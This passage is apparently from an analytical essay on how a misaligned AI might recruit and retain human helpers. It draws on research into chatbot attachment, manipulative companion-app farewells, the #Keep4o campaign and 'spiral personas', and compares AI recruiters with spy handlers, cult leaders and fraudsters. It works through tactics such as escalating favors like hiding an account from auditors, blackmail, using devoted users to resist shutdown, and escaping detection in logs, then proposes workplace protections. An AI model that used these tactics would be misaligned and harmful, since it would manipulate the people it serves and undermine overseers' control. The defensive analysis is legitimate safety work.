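Attachment takes longer to measure. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran two trials with a total of 3,534 British adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). In the first, 2,028 people talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89 percent finished. In the second, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

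The researchers made five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship, by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity. Users can't easily override this change by asking the model to behave differently. The researchers then tracked how much people liked the chatbot and how much they wanted to keep talking to it. Liking and wanting usually go together, but not always. For example, a smoker can crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure.

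In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Yet people's sadness when conversations ended grew by about 2 points a week, and it grew faster with the warm versions. Those versions also made people more interested in having an AI companion in future.

About 23 percent of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. About one more person in every 23 developed this pattern with a warm version than with a cold one. The difference was one in 11 when people also discussed personal matters instead of politics.

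Much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. At the end, 44 percent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it. Some were probably just being polite, since people who had talked to a chatbot only once also said goodbye, though their odds of doing so were about half as high.

Too much affection could hurt an AI's attempt to keep a helper, since the warmest version of the chatbot did worse than a moderately warm one. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations made little difference to people's attachment, although they noticed that it remembered. The subject of conversation mattered more. People who discussed personal matters scored almost 9 points higher than those who discussed politics on a measure of reliance that included acting on the chatbot's advice.

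The month of warm conversation also led people to see the chatbot as more of a friend and less of a tool, and made them somewhat more likely to think that AI systems are conscious. Someone who believes this may be easier to recruit as a knowing ally, because helping the AI could seem kind. Participants weren't asked for that kind of help, however, and the trial found no benefit to their emotional or social health from the warm versions.

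Another trial found much less attraction. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with an AI companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming.

Both trials gave people a chatbot they hadn't chosen. People who seek out a companion chatbot may become more attached. The Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) cites an earlier finding that about half the users of the companion app Replika have a romantic relationship with their AI.

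### Who is still there after a year

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those, 331 (75 percent) were still using chatbots.

That seems far better than the Unification Church, which kept about 40 of 1,000 workshop guests after two years. But Barker counted from people's first workshop, whereas Zhang and colleagues accepted only people who had used the app for more than a month, and half had used it for more than a year. This makes users look more loyal than they are, because it excludes anyone who tried a companion for a weekend and lost interest.

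The 743 people who didn't return could also change the result. About 700 had left the website where the researchers recruited them, so we don't know whether they still used chatbots. The share of the original group still using chatbots could be anywhere from 28 percent, if none of them did, to 91 percent, if all of them did.

In one study, people who used chatbots heavily at the start were more likely to keep using them. People who used them mainly for companionship, or who confided in them more, were no more likely than others to continue. This suggests that daily routine keeps people using a chatbot more than affection does. Everyone in the study had talked to at least three characters, so a person could stay loyal to the app while dropping one character for another. An AI that needed a particular human ally would need that person to be loyal to it specifically.

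Users who remained most involved with chatbots reported lower wellbeing, mostly explained by their spending less time with other people. If chatbot use reduces that time, it may gradually weaken the outside ties that make it easier to stop using chatbots. But the same follow-up survey measured current chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing, so people who already had little company may have turned to chatbots more.

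### Apps that make it awkward to leave

Some companion apps try to prolong the conversation when a user says goodbye. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in 1,200 short chats on six apps and then say goodbye. On five apps, 37 percent of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative. Some tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon or hinted at a secret, and others described grabbing the user by the arm. The rate was 59 percent on PolyBuzz and 13.5 percent on Chai. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies in 200 chats.

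In an experiment on whether these replies work, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. They stayed another 16 seconds on average when the chatbot replied with an ordinary farewell, and 98 seconds when it said it wanted to tell them one more thing. Curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement, while enjoyment and guilt did not. In three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they wanted to leave.

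In another experiment, the same kinds of reply made people more inclined to quit the app and criticize it to others. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps lose many users over time. A tactic that keeps someone on the app for another minute may therefore make them less likely to come back next month, which supports premise 3. However, the experiment measured what people said they would do, not whether they quit.

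The companies have a reason to want such replies, because they earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. But De Freitas and colleagues studied the apps from outside, so they couldn't tell whether a developer had asked for the manipulative replies or the models had learned them in training.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that training could encourage attachment without anyone intending it, because companies often train models on people's reactions to single conversations, when warmth is most appealing. They scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and newer models tended to score higher on relationship-seeking. Users' own needs also contribute to attachment. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) points out that companions are available at any hour, cost little or nothing, and never seem annoyed by too many messages.

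### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model known for its warmth, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 posts that used the hashtag on X between August 6 and 14. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described a practical dependence on it, for example in creative work. About 6 percent expressed both.

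Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. Of the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (52 percent) also talked about users' rights, compared with about 15 percent of the other posts. Expressions of grief and betrayal were about equally common in both groups. The sample is small, however, and Lai treats the link as an association. People who already see model choice as a right may be more likely to describe its removal as forced.

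The posts came from just 381 accounts, all of which had joined the conversation about keeping the model, so the 27 percent is a share of posts in a protest, not of GPT-4o's users in general.

The protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months, which is the kind of help an AI trying to avoid a shutdown would want. Lai studied public posts rather than users' conversations with the model, so we can't tell whether it encouraged anyone to campaign. Its usual manner could have won users' loyalty without that. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the model's style as overly flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that some users had never had anyone support them before.

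OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, on the grounds that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026) calculates that this was about 800,000 people. Campaigners replied that the figure was misleading because ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 and free users couldn't select the old model.

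量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet also known as QbitAI, reports that a petition to keep GPT-4o had 23,930 signatures by October 11. Another petition, with 472 signatures, asked OpenAI to release the model's weights, the trained values that would let other people run it. About thirty people carried hundreds of paper cranes to a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco.

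Far fewer people took part in actions that required more effort or technical interest, so a large number of sympathizers can include very few who will turn up. The numbers don't measure how many people lost interest, since a signature stays on a petition after the signer has moved on, and many supporters probably lived too far away to attend a vigil.

A small core of campaigners was still active eight months after the model's retirement. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release the weights, or at least promise not to delete them. A supporter published another proposal in October. 量子位 observes that the campaigners had asked for less and less, and that OpenAI hadn't replied. Asking OpenAI not to delete the weights was a modest demand, since Anthropic had promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly.

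The campaign won a reprieve, but the company still retired the model once nearly everyone else had moved to newer ones. This is discouraging for any plan that relies on devoted users to prevent a shutdown. A movement might do better if it included politicians, or if far more people depended on the model.

People may also defend a model simply because it is useful. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reports similar complaints in November 2026 about the planned retirement of GPT-5.6. Users praised its writing and its value for cybersecurity research, and one said they would cancel their subscription. By contrast, Lai found that few GPT-4o users talked about moving to another service. Many believed their companion existed only in that model and couldn't be taken elsewhere.

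### Users who work for a persona

Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes a closer kind of cooperation. Lopez read hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts for the essay, which is about personas, the characters that a model adopts in conversation. Lopez calls one type "spiral personas" because they constantly write about spirals, which seem to stand for consciousness and unity among AIs.

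According to Lopez, such cases were almost unknown before January 2025 and multiplied in early April. A typical user reports having "awakened" an AI, usually GPT-4o, and starts posting its manifestos on forums about AI sentience. Posts about the user's earlier interests taper off. In time the persona begins to direct a project. Many users spread "seeds", prompts designed to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. They may also save "spores", records that would let their persona reappear later or on another company's model.

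Other users set up forums and websites or campaign for AI rights. Some of their writing is meant to end up in the training data of future models. Eventually a user may do little except copy and paste messages in long conversations between their AI persona and another user's.

Some users knowingly help an AI for months, although they could stop at any time. This is the nearest thing here to sustained cooperation. When moderators remove their posts, these users carry on or start their own forums. The forums connect them with other believers, which a single persuader can't normally do.

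But the work is easy and carries little risk, and almost anyone could do it, unlike the work of a technician who lies to auditors.

Lopez looked for accounts that fitted the pattern, so the essay shows that such users exist but not how common they are. Someone who tried a seed, talked to a persona for a week and got bored would probably have left nothing to find. The essay therefore gives no retention rate either.

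Lopez also had few transcripts of private conversations, so we usually can't tell whether the persona or the user proposed a project. The month-by-month sequence combines many cases, and Lopez says the stages vary in timing and order. The essay lists psychedelics, heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but these are impressions because there was no comparison group.

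Lopez calls the relationship parasitic when it harms the user, and notes that a biological parasite doesn't need to intend anything. But Lopez concludes that the personas genuinely care about the spiral, because they discuss it so much with each other. Those discussions are weak evidence, since language models tend to continue in the style of what they have just read. Two models that exchange mystical text will probably produce more of it. Lopez thinks the few personas opposed to spiralism were mirroring their users, and the same could be true of many that embraced it.

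The timing suggests a change in the model was involved. Lopez suspects an update to GPT-4o on March 27, 2025, because the surge came soon afterward. The update best known for excessive flattery came a month later. ChatGPT's new ability to remember past chats, which users also credit, arrived on April 10, after the surge had begun. If an update was responsible, many users became attached to personas that hadn't existed a few weeks earlier and could not have planned their own appearance.

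Unlike the #Keep4o campaigners, these users often move a persona to another company's model, and Lopez reports that the persona frequently suggests the move. So retiring the original model might not end their cooperation.

### What a parasite model predicts

In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas asks what the comparison with parasites predicts. Douglas argues that what reproduces is the pattern of information that passes between people and models, and that the persona is more like a symptom of that pattern. A pattern could therefore spread in a way that harms people even if each persona were friendly and had no intention to deceive.

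A parasite that takes more from its host gains more at first, but may kill the host before it can spread. How much harm it can do and still survive depends on how it gets from one host to the next. Douglas applies this to four routes:

| How the pattern spreads | What it needs from the person | Harm it can do and still spread |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship | To keep functioning and coming back | Little |
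| Posts and online forums | To stay well enough to post | More |
| Text that enters the training data of later models | To upload it | A great deal |
| Messages between AIs | Nothing, once people are no longer involved | No limit from the need to keep a person well |

For example, suppose a mild persona gets two posts a week from a user for a year, or 104 in total. A harmful one gets 20 posts a week, but the user breaks down after four weeks, for a total of 80. If each post is equally likely to attract a new user, the mild persona spreads further. But Douglas notes that a person in crisis can attract attention. If that made each of the harmful persona's posts twice as effective, its 80 posts would attract as many new users as 160 of the mild persona's.

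Handlers face a similar tradeoff and deliberately protect the agents they recruit. In Douglas's model, such protection can arise without planning, because patterns that destroy the people they depend on tend to disappear.

The model works less well for private relationships. If a persona stays with one person for years and never spreads, natural selection can't make such personas common. Something else would have to, such as companies keeping the AI behavior that retains subscribers.

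Douglas predicts that distinct varieties of the personas will have appeared by late 2026, some suited to long relationships and others to rapid spread on particular platforms. Features that help them spread, such as appeals for AI rights, should last longer than decorative ones such as alchemical symbols. If companies try to suppress the personas, subtler ones should emerge within months.

Douglas would count it against the model if the personas still looked alike in late 2026, or if they used several routes at once. Lopez had already described users who combined public forums, seeds and writing aimed at future training data. Checking for distinct varieties would take another survey like Lopez's. Even then, Douglas cautions, a phenomenon with few users may not have had time to diverge.

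Douglas also acknowledges differences from biology. Ideas can recombine much more freely than genes, and language models may be able to reason about which approaches work. Companies can replace a model within months and change how the next one behaves, whereas parasites usually evolve alongside their hosts over long periods.

A reader's comment on the essay offers an explanation in which nothing has to reproduce. Models are trained on a lot of vaguely spiritual writing, which some users find captivating. A model trained to hold people's attention could learn to produce such text when a conversation moves in that direction, and perhaps to steer receptive users toward it. The commenter doubts that GPT-4o could have learned to reshape someone's personality over months, because its training would have had to link each message to the user's behavior much later.

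If the commenter is right, companies could prevent many new cases by changing what they reward in training, but if Douglas is right, the personas could return through seeds that users had saved. Lopez tried a few of these seeds on GPT-5, and they worked about half the time, though many users in these communities considered GPT-5 less prone to such personas.

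## How an AI differs from a handler, a cult leader and a fraudster

An AI could talk to thousands of people at once, but it couldn't meet any of them in person, legally own the money it paid them or count on still being in use next year. So a method that works for a handler, a cult leader or a fraudster may work better or worse for an AI.

### Attention, patience and memory

*The Digital Case Officer*, published in September 2025 by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, describes in detail what AI could take over from a handler. SCSP held workshops with former intelligence officers, lawyers and people from AI companies. In the paper's opening scenario, which a language model wrote, software finds a disaffected government researcher and chats with them online for a week. A human officer then takes over and arranges a meeting. Romance-baiting compounds divide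 the work in a similar way.

SCSP expects that software could also help after recruitment, by giving security advice, watching for signs of stress and adjusting payments to what the agent delivers. But it assumes the AI works for a government, which would supply the money, the goals and the legal authority. An AI with its own aims would have to find these itself. The report is also a forecast and doesn't test whether any of this works.

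An AI could sustain cooperation more easily because it could give many people attention. One handler in a war zone could spare an agent only 15 minutes at a time, whereas an AI could answer hundreds of helpers whenever they wrote. But having more helpers increases the risk of exposure. If each informed helper has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting the AI in any month, the chance that nobody reports it within a year falls from 89 percent with ten helpers to 9 percent with 200.

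An AI also has an advantage in patience. Handlers move to new posts and scam workers have quotas, but an AI could keep up small talk for months until someone had a grievance or needed money.

Memory probably helps an AI less than one might expect. When Kirk and colleagues let a chatbot remember earlier conversations, the memory made little difference to how attached people became. A good memory may do more to prevent mistakes that would make a helper suspicious. SCSP points out that an AI could recall past conversations word for word and keep a false story consistent.

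### Contact without meetings

SCSP wants a person to choose whom to target, make the final decision to recruit, and approve risky tasks. These rules assign responsibility, and an AI with its own aims could ignore them. SCSP also argues that an algorithm can't build the trust needed to persuade someone to betray their country. That claim is hard to reconcile with its own description of an AI that chats with a target for months "until trust is established". In the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, volunteers trusted a language model more than a human partner, although they were only asked to install an app.

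SCSP warns, more convincingly, that a recruited agent who found out they had risked their life for a machine might feel betrayed and stop cooperating. An AI that poses as a person therefore has an extra secret to keep. An AI that is open about being one avoids this problem, as with the users who promote spiral personas knowing that they are AIs.

Kyle Cunliffe, who studies espionage at the University of Salford, doubts that remote contact can replace meetings. *Hard target espionage in the information era* (Cunliffe, 2021) cites a former CIA officer who thinks even video calls build less trust than meetings, because they hide many nonverbal cues. The FBI agent Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow without meeting his handlers, but Cunliffe regards him as an exception because he was a professional who could set his own terms and the Russians had no reason to doubt his information.

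An AI's lack of physical presence probably makes lasting cooperation harder, especially when helpers know they are taking a serious risk. Money mules are a partial counterexample. One of them, Garrick Stafford, collected payments for "Sarah" during nearly two years of texting, but he faced less danger than a spy in Moscow and didn't understand what he was doing.

An AI that never visits the site also depends more than a human handler does on what its helpers send, which makes their work harder to check. Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former CIA officer writing about human handlers, warns in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that recruited agents can use language models to invent plausible intelligence and other AI tools to fake photographs. Software that detects lies from facial movements might help. One system was 98 percent accurate in a laboratory, though Mulligan expects it to do worse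 in the field.

Online messages may also become less persuasive as people learn what AI can do. Mulligan argues that people can't tell whether a message tailored to persuade them is convincing because it is true or because it is well written, so they should trust electronic messages less and meetings more. This change would most hinder an AI that pretends to be a distant friend. It would matter less for an AI adviser whose answers people can check against results.

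### Money, threats and promises

AI agents can already pay strangers for errands. Mehta and Deshkumar note that criminals used to find accomplices through personal contacts, encrypted messages or hidden forums, whereas an AI agent can now hire people through an ordinary marketplace. But to keep paying them, the AI needs a steady source of money, and whoever owns the account can close it.

An AI employer also depends on other people to carry out its threats. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* describes how Andon Labs asked its AI manager, Luna, to review a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna first suggested a formal warning, then recommended dismissal after further guidance. The company employed the worker, so it had to decide whether to follow that advice.

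An AI could threaten to reveal what a helper had done, but carrying out the threat might lead investigators to the AI's own messages and get it shut down. A handler who exposes an agent risks less, since he loses one source. The threat is more believable if the AI can send evidence anonymously or runs on computers that its developer doesn't control. Still, Burkett and the former CIA officers whom SCSP cites say that blackmail works badly.

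An AI's lack of legal standing is a clearer disadvantage. Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems are the property of the companies that make them, and that any contract an AI signs is unenforceable at best. They propose giving advanced AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. People and AIs could then make many small bargains, such as trading computing power for a medical discovery, and both would have more to lose from conflict.

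Some American states are moving in the opposite direction. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws denying AI legal personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* also lists Tennessee. A bill in Ohio would also bar AI systems from owning property, running a business or marrying, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025).

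An AI's lack of legal rights matters most for ordinary, lawful work, where a human employer could offer a contract that a court would enforce. In secret work, an intelligence service can rely on the state's promises instead, but an AI without a government or company behind it would have trouble making believable promises. It could ask a person to sign contracts and hold money on its behalf, but it would then depend on that person's loyalty.

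### Records and replacement

Handlers try to leave no trace of their meetings, but a commercial chatbot's conversations usually pass through its provider's computers. *Cyber-enabled tradecraft and contemporary espionage* (Cunliffe, 2023) illustrates the danger of message records with the case of a foreign handler called Feige, who directed a Chinese recruit called Li for several years through the messaging service QQ. When the authorities narrowed their search, Feige's old messages reportedly revealed about forty other suspected spies.

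Stored messages don't protect anyone until someone reads them. Cunliffe also reports that German intelligence accused China of approaching more than 10,000 Germans on sites such as LinkedIn, but struggled to tell these approaches from ordinary networking. An AI's attempts to recruit helpers could be similarly hard to spot in chatbot logs. It might work with many helpers for a long time without attracting attention, then lose them all at once when one of them reported it and someone read the logs. Its records therefore make lasting cooperation harder, even if they don't make early discovery much more likely.

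A private system isn't necessarily safer. Cunliffe describes reports that flaws in the CIA's own online system for contacting agents led to arrests and executions in China and Iran. Some officers then went back to meeting agents in person.

A newer model may also replace the AI before it can keep its promises. Some recruited agents have second thoughts when a new handler takes over, but the same government still owes them payment. A company could replace an AI with one that has different aims. Salib and Goldstein argue that the company would have good reason to do so, since a system that shares 40 percent of its owner's goals is worth much less than one that shares 80 percent.

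The prospect of retirement also gives the AI less reason to be honest. In the earlier game, a stranger who could gain 20 by cheating had reason to keep paying only if the chance of another round was at least 0.89. Suppose a round lasts a month and the helper has a 1 percent chance of leaving each month. If the AI has a one-in-six chance of being retired each month, the chance of another round is 0.83, which is too low. If its monthly chance of retirement is one in 24, the chance of another round is 0.95, so it has reason to keep the bargain.

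Replacing an AI matters less to its helpers if the next model shares its aims and keeps its promises. Models have already left instructions for future versions of themselves, but a helper would have no easy way to tell whether a successor would follow them. Devoted users may campaign to keep a model, as GPT-4o's did, but the company decides whether to retire it.

### An employee and an AI adviser

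Suppose an employee who manages a company's suppliers has come to rely on an AI adviser for help with contracts, difficult emails and a hostile manager. Over six months, the AI asks for small favors. First it asks for a copy of the staff directory, which it says will help it give better advice. Later it asks the employee to approve a small payment for extra computing, and then to leave one of the AI's accounts off a list for the auditors.

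Online spy recruiters use a similar progression. According to Al Majalla's *China's increasingly effective spy tactics raise alarm in the West*, they may first ask for information that looks insignificant, then change their requests once the person trusts them.

If fraud is the right model, the employee keeps doing favors because of a false belief about what they will bring, such as a promotion the AI claims to be helping to arrange. The employee starts to doubt this when the promotion doesn't come or a friend asks an awkward question, and the AI offers excuses. The employee stops on learning the truth, unless the AI gets what it needs and loses interest first. Some money mules avoid finding out what they are doing, so the employee might instead stop asking questions and carry on.

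If espionage is a guide, the employee's motive will change over time. At first they want help with the hostile manager. By the fifth month they have broken company rules and are afraid of losing their job. They may begin to have doubts when the manager leaves and they no longer need that help. In Spyscape's *Agent Handling 101*, the former CIA officer Ryan Hillsberg says that recruits who suspect he befriended them only to use them tend to dismiss the thought with "No, I'm different". An employee with doubts would probably make excuses, delay, or move to a job without access to what the AI wants, rather than refuse outright. They might confess if they thought it was safe.

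On the cult model, the employee keeps cooperating because the AI has become their main source of company and has given them a sense of purpose. A tiring month or a holiday with friends might be enough to make them lose interest, even if they learned nothing new and still believed the AI's cause was good. Since the employee still has colleagues and a home life, this model predicts that they will probably stop fairly soon unless they were already isolated.

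### The trusted adviser

A simpler explanation is that the employee cooperates because the AI gives good advice. People routinely send documents to an accountant or sign a lawyer's forms without checking every detail, because the adviser has been useful before and knows more than they do. The employee may see the favors the AI asks for in the same way, as part of getting help with the job.

Under this model, the employee may never doubt the adviser. They aren't lonely or afraid, and most of what they believe about the adviser is true. They will probably leave when the advice gets worse, a better service appears or the company changes supplier. An employer who watches for secrecy or distress would miss this employee.

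But good advice doesn't by itself give the AI power over the employee, who loses nothing by refusing a request if the AI keeps helping just as much afterward. Making its help depend on favors would give the employee a reason to comply, but also a reason to be suspicious. A client would be suspicious too if an accountant refused to finish a tax return until the client did them a favor. The AI would do better to present each request as necessary for the work, since the employee may be unable to tell whether it is.

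A human adviser's clients can sue, complain to a professional body or ask a competitor for a second opinion, but the employee lacks these protections. The Ohio bill would prevent an AI system from bearing liability, so any penalty would have to fall on a person or company. Penalizing its developer would deter a misaligned AI only if the AI cared about the consequences, such as being shut down.

An investigator could test these explanations by looking at what makes the employee stop helping the AI. If the AI's advice became noticeably worse, a satisfied client would look elsewhere, while a frightened employee would keep doing favors. If the employer promised not to punish past violations, the frightened employee might stop, but the satisfied client wouldn't see anything to confess. An employee attached to the AI might continue in both cases.

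The adviser model fits the first few months best, because the favors are harmless and the employee benefits from the advice. The espionage model becomes more useful once a favor breaks a rule the employee knows about. An AI could therefore begin with ordinary good service and gain a hold over the employee later, without ever needing a cult leader's charm.

### Protections for each case

Each model suggests a different weak point. The table shows how four protections might work, depending on why the employee is cooperating.

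| Protection | Deceived, as in fraud | Afraid to stop, as in espionage | Isolated, as in a cult | Satisfied with the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before a payment or favor | May correct the false belief | Comes too late to remove the fear | The employee may ask the AI about it and accept its answer | Easy to dismiss unless it explains what is wrong |
| Safe way to confess | Useful once the employee has doubts | Reduces the cost of stopping | Works better if it comes with personal support | Little use, since nothing seems wrong |
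| Outside friendships | A friend may confirm a suspicion | Helps only if the employee dares to tell someone | Replaces some of what the employee would lose | Helps if the friend understands the work |
| Independent check of the advice | May expose the lie | Doesn't remove the fear | The employee may not want one | Can reveal that a request was unnecessary |

Warnings have a mixed record even in fraud. They seem to stop most money mules, but they didn't stop Lori Ann Kimball. Copying a staff directory or omitting an account from a list involves no payment, so a bank would have no chance to intervene. The company would need other checks, such as requiring a colleague's approval whenever an AI asks for an exception to a rule.

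Employees would learn to ignore warnings if they saw too many. Suppose one in 10,000 requests from AI advisers is part of a harmful plan, and a warning system catches 90 percent of harmful requests but flags 1 percent of innocent ones. Fewer than one warning in a hundred would be correct. Warnings would be more useful if the company limited them to the few actions that matter most, such as hiding something from an auditor.

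An employer could adapt Charney's exit proposal for spies and give employees a safe way to confess, by promising that anyone who quickly reported an improper favor would keep their job. The promise might make some people less careful, so it could exclude those who had profited or caused serious harm. The employer could use the AI's stored messages to help check what the employee said.

Early reporting can also let others use the conversation against the deceiver. Cunliffe describes a US diplomatic official who reported that a Russian operative had tried to pressure them by email. American security officials replied in the official's name and arranged their own meeting with the Russian. An employer might likewise continue an employee's conversation with an AI to find out what the AI wanted, though the AI could notice a change in the writing.

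Friendships are the hardest of these protections for an employer to provide. Galanter's study suggests friends may prevent dependence as well as help someone leave. But friends can only help with what they hear about, and the employee may never mention a favor that seems routine. Friends may also use the same AI and repeat its reassurances. A second AI has a similar weakness if it comes from the same developer or shares the first one's aims. The employee would get a more independent opinion from an experienced colleague who could say whether the auditors needed to see that account.
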